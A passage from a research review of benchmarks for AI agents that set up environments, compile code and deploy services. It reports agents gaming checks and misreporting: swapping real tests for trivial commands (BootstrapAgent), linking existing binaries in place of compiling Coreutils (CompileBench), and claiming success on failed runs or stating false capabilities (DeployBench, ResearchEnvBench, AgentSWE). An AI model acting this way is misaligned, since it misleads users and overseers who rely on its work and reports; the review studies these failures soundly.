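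*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that this helps. The system adapts SWE-agent to setup and adds 667 fixes from earlier runs on other repositories. Each fix describes a problem, explains the solution and gives a command. For example, one covers Rust builds that fail because a system library is missing, and its command installs the library. Before EnvPilot starts work, a model reads the repository, predicts what might go wrong and retrieves ten relevant fixes.

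Chen and colleagues tested EnvPilot on AES-Bench, their own set of 112 tasks in nine programming languages. A task passes if the project's tests run to the end, even if some of them fail. A language model checks this from the logs, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 98% of 460 runs. With DeepSeek-V3, EnvPilot passed an average of 62.2% of tasks over three runs without the stored fixes and 74.1% with them, and every run with the fixes scored higher than the best run without them.

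The fixes didn't help with every language. On C and C++ projects, EnvPilot solved 17 of 25 tasks without them and 15 with them. But it solved 20 when Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved entries from 10 to 15, so a difference of two tasks doesn't mean much. The only other model they tested was GPT-4o mini, and both models are now old.

SetupX also records how often each stored fix has worked. It tries a fix from a snapshot of the container and can return to any earlier snapshot if the fix causes problems later. In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared eight systems on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench, using the model qwen3.5-plus for all of them. ExecutionAgent succeeded on 59% of the repositories, Claude Code on 73%, SetupX without stored fixes on 82%, and the complete SetupX on 92%. The stored fixes therefore account for about half of the complete system's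 lead over Claude Code, and the rest of the scaffold accounts for the other half.

The stored fixes came from runs on EnvBench repositories, but Zhou and colleagues removed all entries from the 100 test repositories. The fixes no longer helped when the researchers added irrelevant entries and let SetupX use the closest matches without a second selection step. SetupX then scored 81%, about the same as with no stored fixes.

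SetupX's scores come from two language-model agents rather than EnvBench's pass rule. One agent searches the finished environment for problems that the setup caused, and the other checks each reported problem. Zhou and colleagues designed this procedure themselves and used it for every system, so it could favour environments built the way SetupX builds them.

BootstrapAgent saves what it learns about a repository for the next agent that works there, in a folder with a setup script, health checks, a test command and notes on earlier repairs. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Multi-Docker-Eval, report in *BootstrapAgent* that the system succeeded on 197 of 212 repositories from three benchmarks, compared with 179 for the February version of HerAgent.

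The systems in this comparison used different models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash for BootstrapAgent and GPT-5 for the published HerAgent results. BootstrapAgent also has its own pass rule, which requires its setup, health checks and chosen test command to work in a clean container. Fu and colleagues give HerAgent 104 successes on the Repo2Run repositories, but Li and colleagues had reported 110. With the higher number, BootstrapAgent's lead shrinks from 18 repositories to 12.

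The folder did save time for a later agent. Claude Code took a median of 346 seconds to set up a repository without it and 250 seconds with it. Creating the folder took a median of 24.6 minutes, so at roughly 97 seconds saved per session, it would take about 15 later sessions to make up that time.

An agent that can choose its own test command can easily cheat by replacing a real test with a trivial command, such as one that prints a version number. To prevent this, BootstrapAgent compares each repair with its original plan, and it caught 11 such cases among the 212 repositories.

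In EvoConfig, a second agent examines the result of each command, suggests repairs and adjusts its own rules during the task. EvoConfig keeps nothing between repositories. *EvoConfig* (Guo, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with Repo2Run on the same models. With GPT-4o, EvoConfig succeeded on 88.1% of Repo2Run's 420 repositories, compared with 86.0% for Repo2Run. With GPT-3.5-turbo on 324 EnvBench repositories, EvoConfig succeeded on 78.1% and Repo2Run on 71.0%. Both models are old, as is GPT-4o mini.

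Guo and colleagues applied Repo2Run's pass rule to the EnvBench repositories, so the 78.1% can't be compared with scores under EnvBench's own rule.

### Model or scaffold?

*RAT* gives the most direct answer, because it tests two scaffolds with the same four models. The scores are the average share of tests that pass on Python repositories from RATBench:

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-30B | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-5 | GPT-5.2 |
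|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 33.2% | 44.8% | 59.3% | 25.1% |
| RAT | 47.2% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 86.8% |

Replacing the weakest model with the strongest raised the score by 40 points in RAT but lowered it by eight points in Repo2Run. The paper describes the benefit of stronger models as consistent across both scaffolds, which doesn't fit its result for GPT-5.2. The drop may be because Repo2Run requires replies in a form that GPT-5.2 doesn't reliably produce, but this is a guess.

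RAT's advantage comes from looking for a suitable Docker image before it starts setup. It searches standard images first and then, for complex projects, the public registry Docker Hub. Without this step, its score with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 63.2% to 40.5%, which is lower than Repo2Run's. Part of RAT's apparent skill at setup is therefore its ability to find an environment that someone else has already prepared. This is a sensible approach, but it means that RAT does not always start from a bare environment.

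In other comparisons, the effect of changing the model ranged from nothing to a large gain. Replacing GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V3 added 29 points to EnvPilot's score and 38 to SWE-agent's score without stored fixes. Moving to GPT-5.4 raised HerAgent's average single-run scores by 7 to 14 points. SetupX already scored 92% with qwen3.5-plus, which left little room to improve. Its score stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.6, at about ten times the cost.

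The largest and most consistent gain comes from letting the model see errors and respond to them, which nearly every recent scaffold does. Without repairs, BootstrapAgent's success rate fell from 84–96% to 18–40%, depending on the benchmark. The evidence doesn't support crediting fixed shares of the remaining gains to the model and the scaffold, because a strong model needs a scaffold that lets it recover, and a good scaffold improves results more when the model is strong.

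### Rankings that change with the evaluator

Each of these papers ranks its own system first. Pan and colleagues provide a useful check because they compared several of the same systems on another model, scoring them against a fixed number of tests. They also rank their own system first, but they have less reason to favour one of the others over the rest.

| Comparison | In the newer system's own paper | In the study by Pan and colleagues |
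|---|---|---|
| SetupX against Claude Code | 92% to 73% | 45.9% to 50.3% |
| RAT against Repo2Run | 63.2% to 44.8% | 40.4% to 34.7% |
| RAT against SWE-agent, on Python | 63.2% to 15.5% | 40.4% to 35.6% |

The scores aren't comparable, since Pan and colleagues chose harder repositories and used a different model and pass rule. A scaffold that is better in general should still rank higher, but SetupX falls behind Claude Code and most of RAT's lead disappears. Developers know their own system well and have probably adjusted it to the kind of repository in their test, while they run the others more or less as published. Comparisons of one system with and without a single feature, such as EnvPilot's stored fixes, are less affected by this.

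### Where agents stand now

Agents now perform better than their low scores from 2024 and 2025. On ordinary public repositories, HerAgent with GPT-5.4 finds a working setup in 80% to 94% of cases within three runs, and in roughly 70% to 80% in one. GPT-5.4 is the newest model that Li and colleagues tested. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which Yuan and colleagues tested on RepoClean, may do better still.

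Commercial coding agents are harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both tested Claude Code with another company's model, so neither score measures the product as most customers use it.

EnvBench gives the most relevant results for estimating *r*, the share of rejected repositories that an agent can set up, because it leaves out projects that a simple script can install. Agents have reached 44% on one part of EnvBench under the strict import rule, and 92% on another part as judged by SetupX's two agents. Both figures suggest that *r* is now much higher than the first EnvBench results implied, but they are too far apart to settle on a value.

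The high scores are also for the easier kinds of setup. Li and colleagues used only SetupBench's 54 repository tasks and left out the 39 that involve dependency conflicts, databases and background services. Zhou and colleagues did test 22 combinations of repositories that have to work together, such as a client and its server. On manual review, SetupX fully set up 6 and mostly set up another 11. Qwen Code, a general coding agent, also set up 17 at least mostly, but only 1 fully.

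*RAT* also compares its agent with senior engineers on three Python repositories. On average, 91.5% of the tests passed in the agent's environments and 89.4% in the engineers', but the agent took 31 minutes and the engineers took 14. Three repositories are too few to conclude that agents match experienced engineers.

### Setup instructions in the training data

All these benchmarks use public repositories, so a model may have seen the README, the CI files and other people's Dockerfiles during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen related code. Such exposure is especially likely with AES-Bench, which includes only repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Some teams also publish the setup scripts their agents produced, and later models could train on those.

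Choosing recent commits gives less protection here than it does for bug fixes. The fix for a new bug didn't exist when the model was trained, but a project's installation steps may not have changed for years.

Memory alone cannot explain the high scores. If GPT-5 could simply recall how to install these projects, its scripts should have worked without feedback, but they worked for only 9 of the 96 EnvBench repositories and 30 of 122 repositories from Repo2Run. Knowledge from training could still help an agent choose the right version or recognise an error.

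Exposure matters most when a study compares an old model with a new one, because the new model's training data may include more about the same projects. It matters less when a study compares two scaffolds that use the same model, though a scaffold that prompts the model for predictions in advance, as EnvPilot does, may rely more on what the model learned in training.

An agent that remembers how to install a popular public project is as useful to someone who wants it installed as one that works out the steps. But the agent has no remembered steps for a company's private code, so scores on public repositories may overstate how well it would do there. Researchers could measure the difference by testing one model on public and private projects with similar languages, tools and documentation.

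## Benchmarks of compilation, build repair and deployment

Most setup benchmarks so far use Python projects, where an agent is nearly finished once it has installed the right packages. A C or C++ project also has to compile, often with undocumented options and library versions. An online service has to start, reach its database and keep running. Agents' scores on this kind of work range from near zero to perfect, depending on the task.

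### Compiling programs from source

In *CompileBench*, Grabowski (2025) gave 19 models the unmodified source code of programs such as the download tool curl, and a terminal in a Linux container. Each model has to work out the build system, find missing libraries and choose compiler options. Each of the 15 tasks has its own checks. For curl, the compiled program must exist, report the right version and make web requests.

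Nearly every model could build curl with standard settings, and 96% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate fell to 2% when the task required a static build for ARM64. A static program contains all the libraries it needs, and ARM64 is a processor type found in recent Apple computers and many servers. Only Claude Opus 4.1 produced this build. It used 36 commands to download the source code of four libraries, compile each one for ARM64 and link them into curl.

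In *CompileBench*, a note on the September 2025 leaderboard, Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.1 completed all 15 tasks within three attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each completed 93%. All three models are now old.

One task used the 2003 source code of GNU Coreutils, a set of basic commands such as `cp` and `ls`. GPT-5 mini could not compile it, so it created links with the expected names to the copies already on the system. Grabowski's checks detected this, but a check of file names alone might not have.

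CompileBench uses famous projects, whereas *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) starts from a random sample of 385 C and C++ repositories with at least 50 stars. Experts tried to compile each one by hand and kept 148, all of which they managed to build. They dropped projects that target another operating system, contain nothing to build, lack essential files or have errors that the experts could not fix.

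The agent starts in an Ubuntu 22.04 container with few packages. Under the strict pass rule, the build has to produce every program file on a list that the experts wrote for that project. Earlier tools had counted a build as complete if it left any program file at all, which is a much weaker test:

| Method | Any program file | Every expected file |
|---|---|---|
| GHCC, which follows fixed rules | 30.2% | 10.1% |
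| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one set of commands | 64.9% | 37.2% |
| OSS-Build-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.2% | 67.6% |

Zhang and colleagues developed OSS-Build-Agent, which looks for build instructions and revises its commands after errors. With the model o3-mini, it passed 48.0% of projects using only the README, 63.1% when it could follow links to other documents, and 68.2% when it received the correct instructions. Good instructions seem to matter more for OSS-Build-Agent than for Installamatic, which gained at most about four points from them on Python projects.

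The choice of repositories also made a large difference. *CompileAgent* (2025) presents an earlier system that compiled 89% of 100 popular projects, which averaged more than 8,000 stars. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of only about 50% on the random sample. Popular projects tend to have better documentation, and models may also remember how to build them.

### One build failure from error message to fix

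The repository `s9xie/hed` is part of the random sample. Its code is about ten years old and was written for Ubuntu 14 and version 3 of OpenCV, an image-processing library. Zhang and colleagues describe what happened when an agent tried to build it on a newer system:

1. The compiler stopped at line 288 of `window_data_layer.cpp` because `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR` "was not declared in this scope". It reported the same problem in a second file, `io.cpp`, along with another unknown name, `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_GRAYSCALE`.
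2. The agent recognised both names as old OpenCV constants. The container had OpenCV 4, which calls them `IMREAD_COLOR` and `IMREAD_GRAYSCALE`. The error message mentioned neither OpenCV nor its version.
3. The agent replaced the old names with the new ones in both files.
4. It ran the build again, and the project compiled.

The agent could also have installed an old release of OpenCV and left the source code unchanged, as some evaluations would require. For example, when Pan and colleagues built their reference environments, they rejected any in which a repository file had changed.

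Error messages can also point to the wrong problem. In another repository from the sample, `blitz3d-ng/package`, the last error was that `make` had no rule for the target `install`. Git had earlier blocked the download of some of the project's components because the folder belonged to a different user, so an agent that changed the `make` command would not have fixed the problem.

### Builds that compile but are still wrong

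*ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 compilation errors from the GitHub CI logs of LLVM, RocksDB, OpenSSL and Bitcoin, four large C and C++ projects. The team recreated each failing build in a Docker container and kept an error only if the build failed as before and the developers' fix repaired it. They extracted 4,960 compilation errors from 11,767 logs of failed jobs, but found a matching repair for only 417. After they removed duplicates, 262 errors remained, and the team could reproduce 200 of them.

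The agent starts with a prepared container and a source file that does not compile. A repair counts as a compile success if the build works again. Experts then judge whether the repair also does what the developers intended.

| Model and method | Compiles | Compiles and is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given the relevant files | 146 of 200 (73%) | 82 (41%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the relevant files | 116 (58%) | 73 (37%) |
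| Claude Sonnet 4, given the relevant files | 114 (57%) | 68 (34%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, starting from the error log | 131 (66%) | 84 (42%) |

Almost half of GPT-5's successful builds contained a wrong repair. One OpenSSL error, like the OpenCV one, came from an undefined constant. GPT-5 replaced it with a general error code that appeared nearby. The code compiled, but OpenSSL would then send a misleading warning to the program at the other end of the connection. In the OpenCV case, replacing the constant was correct because the library had only renamed it. Both repairs would pass if compilation were the only criterion.

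Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested repairs to source code. To extract the developers' fix, they kept only the file with the error and the headers it includes, which left out changes to build files. They also installed the missing packages in advance. The results show whether a model can repair code in a working toolchain, but not whether it can assemble the toolchain.

*Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) covers failures with a wider range of causes. Its benchmark is also called Build-bench but is unrelated to the random sample of C and C++ projects. It has 268 Linux packages that build on one processor type and fail on another. The agent receives the package and the log of the failed build, edits source or configuration files, and uploads the result to the Open Build Service, which builds Linux packages. A repair passes if the package then builds on the processor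 type where it had failed.

*A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) has the same design. Its service can report four outcomes to the agent: success, general failure, a faulty build description, or a dependency that cannot be found. Because the build happens on the service and not on the agent's machine, it also serves as a replay.

GPT-5 repaired 103 of the 163 packages that had to move from x86-64 to ARM64 (63%), but only 31 of the 105 that had to move the other way (30%). Feedback again made a large difference. For moves from x86-64 to ARM64, GPT-5 repaired 6% of packages without tools or feedback, 37% after one round with them and 63% after three rounds. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents sometimes edited the right file and then uploaded an old copy of the package.

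### Changing how a project builds

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repairing broken builds and on changing working ones, for instance by moving a project to another build tool. The benchmark covers several stages of running software, and its build tasks come from Java and Go projects. The agent works in a container that already has build tools such as Maven and Gradle.

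In a repair task, the agent must get the project's original build command to finish without an error. The faults include version conflicts, incompatible toolchains and mistakes in build files. In the other tasks, the agent must do something new, such as move a project from Maven to Gradle, and the result has to pass tests written for that task.

The paper gives the number of build tasks as 54 in one place and 48 in another, and it gives two different top scores, 51.85% and 58.33%. Both scores correspond to 28 solved tasks, divided by 54 and by 48. The table uses 54, and all three scaffolds ran Claude Sonnet 4:

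| Scaffold | New build work, 18 tasks | All other build tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6 | 22 | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| OpenHands | 4 | 19 | 23 of 54 (43%) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 6 | 10 | 16 of 54 (30%) |

Claude Code solved a third of the 18 tasks that asked for new build work. It solved between 61% and 73% of the other tasks, which are mostly repairs, depending on which total is right. It outperformed the much simpler mini-SWE-agent only on these other tasks.

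One reason may be that a repair task starts with an error message, while an incomplete build file may cause no error. In one task, an agent had to configure GoReleaser, a tool that packages Go programs, for the web server Caddy. It used the kind of solution found in general documentation, and the resulting file had valid syntax but left out three build options that Caddy needs. Tang and colleagues attribute 37% of the build failures to missing knowledge of this sort, and 23% to poor planning over several steps.

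These tasks are also slow to make. Reproducing one build or monitoring problem often took an expert more than ten hours. When the researchers tried using coding agents to reproduce the problems, the agents tended to introduce a different error that was easier to trigger.

### Deploying a running service

A program that builds may still fail when it runs alongside a database and other services. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 136 deployment tasks. Of these, 37 ask for a single Docker image, 43 use Docker Compose, which starts several containers together, and 56 use Kubernetes, which manages containers and restarts those that fail.

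Each task has a written request, a specification and the source code of a small application. The researchers wrote the applications themselves, so models cannot have seen them in training. In one task, an inventory service with a parts database must report that it is ready only while it can reach the database. The database must keep any added parts when its container is replaced, and Prometheus, a monitoring program, must be able to count the requests. The agent chooses everything else, such as the base image and how to supply the database password safely.

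The agent can build and test its work before it submits. The evaluator then recreates the result from a fresh copy of the application and the configuration files that the task allows, such as Dockerfiles and Kubernetes files, and runs checks that the agent has not seen. Unlike in SetupBench, a database that the agent started by hand does not count. The evaluator also discards changes to the application's code, so the agent could not use a repair like the one for OpenCV.

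The checks have four parts:

- **Build:** the container images build and meet any limits on them.
- **Readiness:** the services start and stay ready for a set period.
- **Behaviour:** the services answer requests correctly and exchange data. Any required alert goes off during a deliberate fault and stays silent otherwise.
- **Conformance:** the deployment follows the remaining rules, such as the number of copies of a service and a ban on readable passwords in files.

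Let *b*, *r*, *e* and *c* stand for build, readiness, behaviour and conformance, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. (This *r* has nothing to do with the earlier share of repositories.) The score is

0.25 × (*b* + *br* + *bre* + *brc*).

A deployment that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25, even if its files follow every other rule. One that fails only on behaviour scores 0.75, and a task counts as resolved only if it scores 1.00.

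Ding and colleagues also submitted unchanged files, a mechanical copy of the specification and a placeholder server. None of these resolved a task. In an early pilot, however, copying the specification had solved some tasks because 58 of the 61 values used in the hidden checks also appeared in the specifications. The researchers discarded those results and rewrote the files.

Seven models tried every task once, with the same simple scaffold and usually a limit of 40 tool calls:

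| Model | All 136 tasks | 66 tasks begun from nothing | 70 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% |

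The order at the top is uncertain because Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 differ by three tasks, which could easily be chance. Of the 136 tasks, 126 were solved by at least one of the seven models, so the models fail on partly different tasks. Claude Opus 5, which was not among the seven, solved four of the remaining ten in a separate trial on earlier versions of the tasks, so the table does not show an upper limit for current models.

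### Where deployments fail

The seven models made 952 attempts, of which 313 failed. More attempts failed at readiness than at any other stage, but more attempts also reached that stage than reached the later ones:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Failed here | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| Behaviour | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

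An attempt that failed on both behaviour and conformance is counted only under behaviour. After accounting for this, deployments that became ready were as likely to behave wrongly as finished builds were to never become ready. A rule that passed every attempt with a successful build, like EnvBench's rule for Java, would have missed 261 of the 313 failures (83%).

Some failures may reflect the limits on tool calls and time. The agent reached a limit in 103 of the 313 failed attempts, but it also did so in another 123 attempts that had already produced a working deployment.

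### Are repairs easier than starting from nothing?

On average, the models resolved 82.0% of the repair tasks and 51.3% of the tasks started from scratch, a gap of 30.7 percentage points. Every model did better on repairs. The gap does not necessarily mean that an existing configuration, even a broken one, raises an agent's success rate by about 30 points.

The two groups contain different tasks, however. Of the 66 tasks that start from scratch, 39 are in families with no repair tasks, such as writing a Dockerfile from source code. Of the 70 repair tasks, 25 are in families with no tasks that start from scratch. Even in families with both kinds, the agent does not face the same problem in both forms.

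All ten tasks that none of the seven models solved required starting from scratch. Without them, the gap would still be about 22 points, so they don't explain all of it. Part of the gap probably comes from the starting point. Repair tasks provide a complete but faulty configuration, and leaving the files unchanged earns an average score of 0.42, compared with 0.004 on the other tasks.

Ding and colleagues made the repair tasks by introducing faults into working configurations. They could remove the configurations from the same tasks and ask agents to write them from scratch, which would show how much of the gap comes from starting with an existing configuration.

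### One engineer and the same model

A junior deployment engineer who had not helped build the benchmark attempted 25 of the tasks by directing Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The engineer resolved 23 (92%), while Claude Sonnet 5 alone had resolved 18 (72%).

The two results differed on seven tasks, and the engineer did better on six of them. If each of those seven were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

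The engineer also had a better scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 had only four basic tools when working alone, while the engineer used Claude Code, which did better than simpler scaffolds on the build tasks in DevOps-Gym. Ding and colleagues did not include a comparison with Claude Code running the same model without an engineer. They also did not record how long the engineer worked, so we don't know how much of the engineer's time the extra successes took.

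The engineer solved one task that all seven models had failed, but Claude Opus 5 solved an earlier version of the same task alone in 13 steps, so the result doesn't show that human judgement was necessary. The comparison is consistent with a large benefit from human direction, but a better scaffold could account for much of the difference.

### What company build systems add

These benchmarks cover common public tools: Make and CMake for C and C++, Maven and Gradle for Java, and Docker and Kubernetes for deployment. The packages come from public sources. In FDE-Bench, for example, agents can reach the public registries for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and Rust, but no task involves a real password or an outside service, and each Kubernetes cluster is a single machine.

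Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry. An agent without access may see the same "not found" message as it would for a misspelt package name. None of the benchmarks here tests whether agents can distinguish missing access from a misspelling, or whether they would install an unrelated public package with the same name.

Some companies keep most of their code in one repository, called a monorepo. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes Google's monorepo, which has billions of lines of code and relies on internal libraries, storage systems and development tools.

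*REAP* (2026) comes closest to testing agents under such conditions. It builds a coding benchmark from requests that developers at a large company made to an agent and the resulting code changes. It also explains why SWE-bench's method of checking out an old commit works badly in a monorepo. Code search and other remote services follow the latest version of the code. Build systems and type checkers often use indexes of the whole repository that expire within days or weeks, and current tools may not be able to rebuild them for an old commit. A container image can preserve the installed packages but not the remote services. *REAP* therefore has to keep renewing its tasks. Because the tasks require code changes, they don't measure whether an agent could set up the environment.

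Other company studies do not evaluate setup either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) has 800 tasks from two company monorepos that average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in its public repositories. Its agents look for bugs in proposed changes and do not build the software. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) studies failures in tests that involve several components, and lists complex environment setup among the problems that researchers have barely explored. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) similarly criticizes published work on agents for saying little about internal tools and complicated build systems.

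Private infrastructure could make setup harder, because an agent cannot look up an internal build tool on the public web. It could also make setup easier, because a company may build everything in one standard way, without the variety found in the random sample of C and C++ projects. If the agent lacks a password or permission to use a registry, a better model will not help, because someone at the company has to grant access.

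## Where setup goes wrong, from records of agents' steps

A pass rate is the share of environments that worked, so it doesn't show whether an agent that failed misread the instructions, chose the wrong repair or stopped too early. Researchers find this out by reading the record of the run, which contains the agent's commands, their output and its final report. These records can also reveal false passes, such as when a test succeeds only because the agent rewrote it.

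### Errors planted in installation instructions

EnConda-Bench, the benchmark in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, uses installation instructions with known mistakes. The researchers chose 323 Python repositories whose READMEs worked, then had Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add errors by changing a sentence or two. The errors have six types:

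| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependency installation | The README leaves out a required package |
| Command usage or syntax | The README says `bob build`, but the project builds with Make |
| File path or missing file | The README gives the wrong name for a folder |
| Logical order | Packages are installed before the project's separate Python environment exists |
| Version compatibility | The README says Python 3.6 works, but the project needs 3.8 |
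| Other | An important explanation is missing or unclear |

To confirm that an error mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write a script that followed the faulty README exactly. If the environment still built and passed its tests, they discarded the error. They avoided stronger models because those might have corrected the mistake without being asked. After further checks, 1,230 READMEs remained. The researchers split and combined these into 4,201 versions with 9,471 errors in total. Most versions have one or two errors.

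The agent starts in a container with Python and Conda. It has to list the errors, suggest a fix for each and submit a setup script. Diagnosis has two scores, one for naming the type of error and one for describing it. Repair has one, for the suggested fix. The last score covers planning and execution together, and is the share of scripts that build the environment and pass the tests.

The evaluation covered GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now old. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

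| Scaffold | Error type (F1) | Description | Fix | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic | 53.8 | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 58.2 | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

(F1 combines the share of planted errors that the agent found with the share of its reported errors that were right.)

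Execution was the weakest stage for all 20 combinations of model and scaffold, and the best result was 22.9%. Scores drop from repair to execution partly because the repair score counts single errors, while a script has to fix every error in its README. An agent that finds the right fix 47.3% of the time would fix both errors in a two-error README about 22% of the time, which is close to Repo2Run's final score. The same calculation gives 13% for OpenHands, which scored 10.6%, and 8% for the model without a scaffold, which scored 3.1%. The estimate is rough because the number of errors varies, but it suggests that the weaker systems also have trouble turning the fixes they suggest into a working script. In some runs, the agent described the right fix and then left it out of the script, or the script introduced a new fault.

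The diagnosis results include many false alarms. Without a scaffold, GPT-4.1 found 90.6% of the planted error types, but only 33.4% of the types it reported were right. The prompt probably encouraged false alarms by listing the six types and telling the agent to look for them. In ordinary work nobody warns the agent that the README is wrong, so the scores don't measure whether it would suspect an error without being told.

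It is also unclear how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Annotators rated the difficulty of tasks from EnConda-Bench and four other setup benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mix of easy, medium and hard tasks was similar across the five. But the published averages, between 3.78 and 4.08, can't be right. For EnConda-Bench, they rated 30 tasks at 1 or 2, 47 at 3 and 23 at 4 or 5, so the average could be at most 3.16.

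### Checking an easier target

A wrong command usually produces an error message, but a test that checks the wrong thing may pass. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, found such misdirected tests in more than half of the failed runs they studied. Each of their 51 tasks gives the agent a published paper, its code and a new virtual machine running minimal Ubuntu. The tasks cover software from AI, computer systems and scientific computing. The agent may not use Docker. After the agent finishes, a hidden check runs a short version of one experiment from the paper. All 51 tasks are possible, since the researchers' own setup scripts pass every check.

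Five models tried each task once in OpenHands. A run could end because the agent declared itself finished or because it ran out of time or steps:

| Model | Pass rate | Runs the agent ended | Of these, passed | Failed, reported as a success | Failed, other report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 31 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.5% | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
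| Grok 4.20 | 11.8% | 32 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.8% | 45 | 3 | 17 | 25 |

Agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves. Their closing notes reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32. Wang, Qian and colleagues count all 92 as mismatches between the report and the result. That is too harsh on the 32, since an agent that reports partial success hasn't claimed to be finished.

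Only one of the 33 runs with the partial label passed, so that label was a good warning. The success label was much less useful. Agents ended 118 runs with it, and at most 58 of those passed, so it was wrong at least half the time.

The three stronger models always ran a substantial test before stopping, but in their failed runs the test was the wrong one or too weak. One task used AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden check ran the paper's own training script on a real language model, and the script stopped because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing.

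The prompt may explain some of these failures. Agents had instructions to run a simple test, such as a small demo, and not the full experiments. A toy model arguably satisfies those instructions. But according to the prompt, someone would run experiments in the environment later, and this environment was not ready for them.

The researchers first scanned the logs for common problems such as crashes, missing packages and compiler errors, and this caught 82 of the 181 failures. Only the checks written for each task caught the other 99.

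In successful runs, agents read logs or changed their approach after 52.9% of failed commands, compared with 36.3% in unsuccessful runs, where they more often kept waiting or retrying. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 85% of the waiting and retrying. It set a time limit on only 2% of its commands, so the shell tool often stopped waiting before a command finished. The difference may therefore reflect how one model used the tool more than how agents in general recover from failures.

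### From installed packages to a running program

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of checks to find where an environment stops working. Its 44 repositories contain recent AI research code, and nearly all can use a graphics processor (GPU). The agent starts in an Ubuntu container with GPU drivers but no machine-learning framework, and it is not allowed to change the repository's existing files.

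| Level | What the evaluator checks | Range across four agents |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Whether pyright can find the imported packages | 23.6–26.6% of imports missing |
| C1 | Whether the main program runs without a GPU | 51.7–58.6% of 29 repositories |
| C2 | Whether the framework can access the GPU | 79.5–93.2% of 44 repositories |
| C3 | Whether the program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8% of 43 repositories |
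| C4 | Whether the program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5% of 32 repositories |
| C5 | How many false statements the agent's reports contain | 4–20 per agent |

The number of repositories varies because some programs cannot run without a GPU and some cannot run on several GPUs. Claude Code had the best multi-GPU result, 12 out of 32, with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7. The other two agents reached 11, so a lead of one repository means little.

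The largest drop comes between C2 and C3. In one example, two agents tried to set up Sapiens, a repository from Facebook's research group. Both installed mmcv, a computer-vision library, and the framework could access the GPU. A test that only imported mmcv would have passed, but training could not start because it needed a compiled part of mmcv that matched the installed versions of PyTorch and the GPU software, and that part was missing. Each agent spent over ten minutes and produced an environment of more than 11 GB.

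For C5, the agent writes a report on its environment, and the evaluator compares the report with the results of the other checks. A statement is false if it gives a Python location that doesn't work, the wrong version of a package, or an ability that the environment lacks. Of the agents' 58 false statements, 55 were about abilities. In one case, an agent reported that a program was ready to run a language model, but a required GPU component was missing.

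Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex made four false statements, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made 20. Codex often left a field blank when it was uncertain, and C5 doesn't penalise blanks, so an agent that reported nothing would get a perfect score. C5 also doesn't include the number of claims each agent made, so it can't show what share of them was false.

Other evidence suggests that an agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure.

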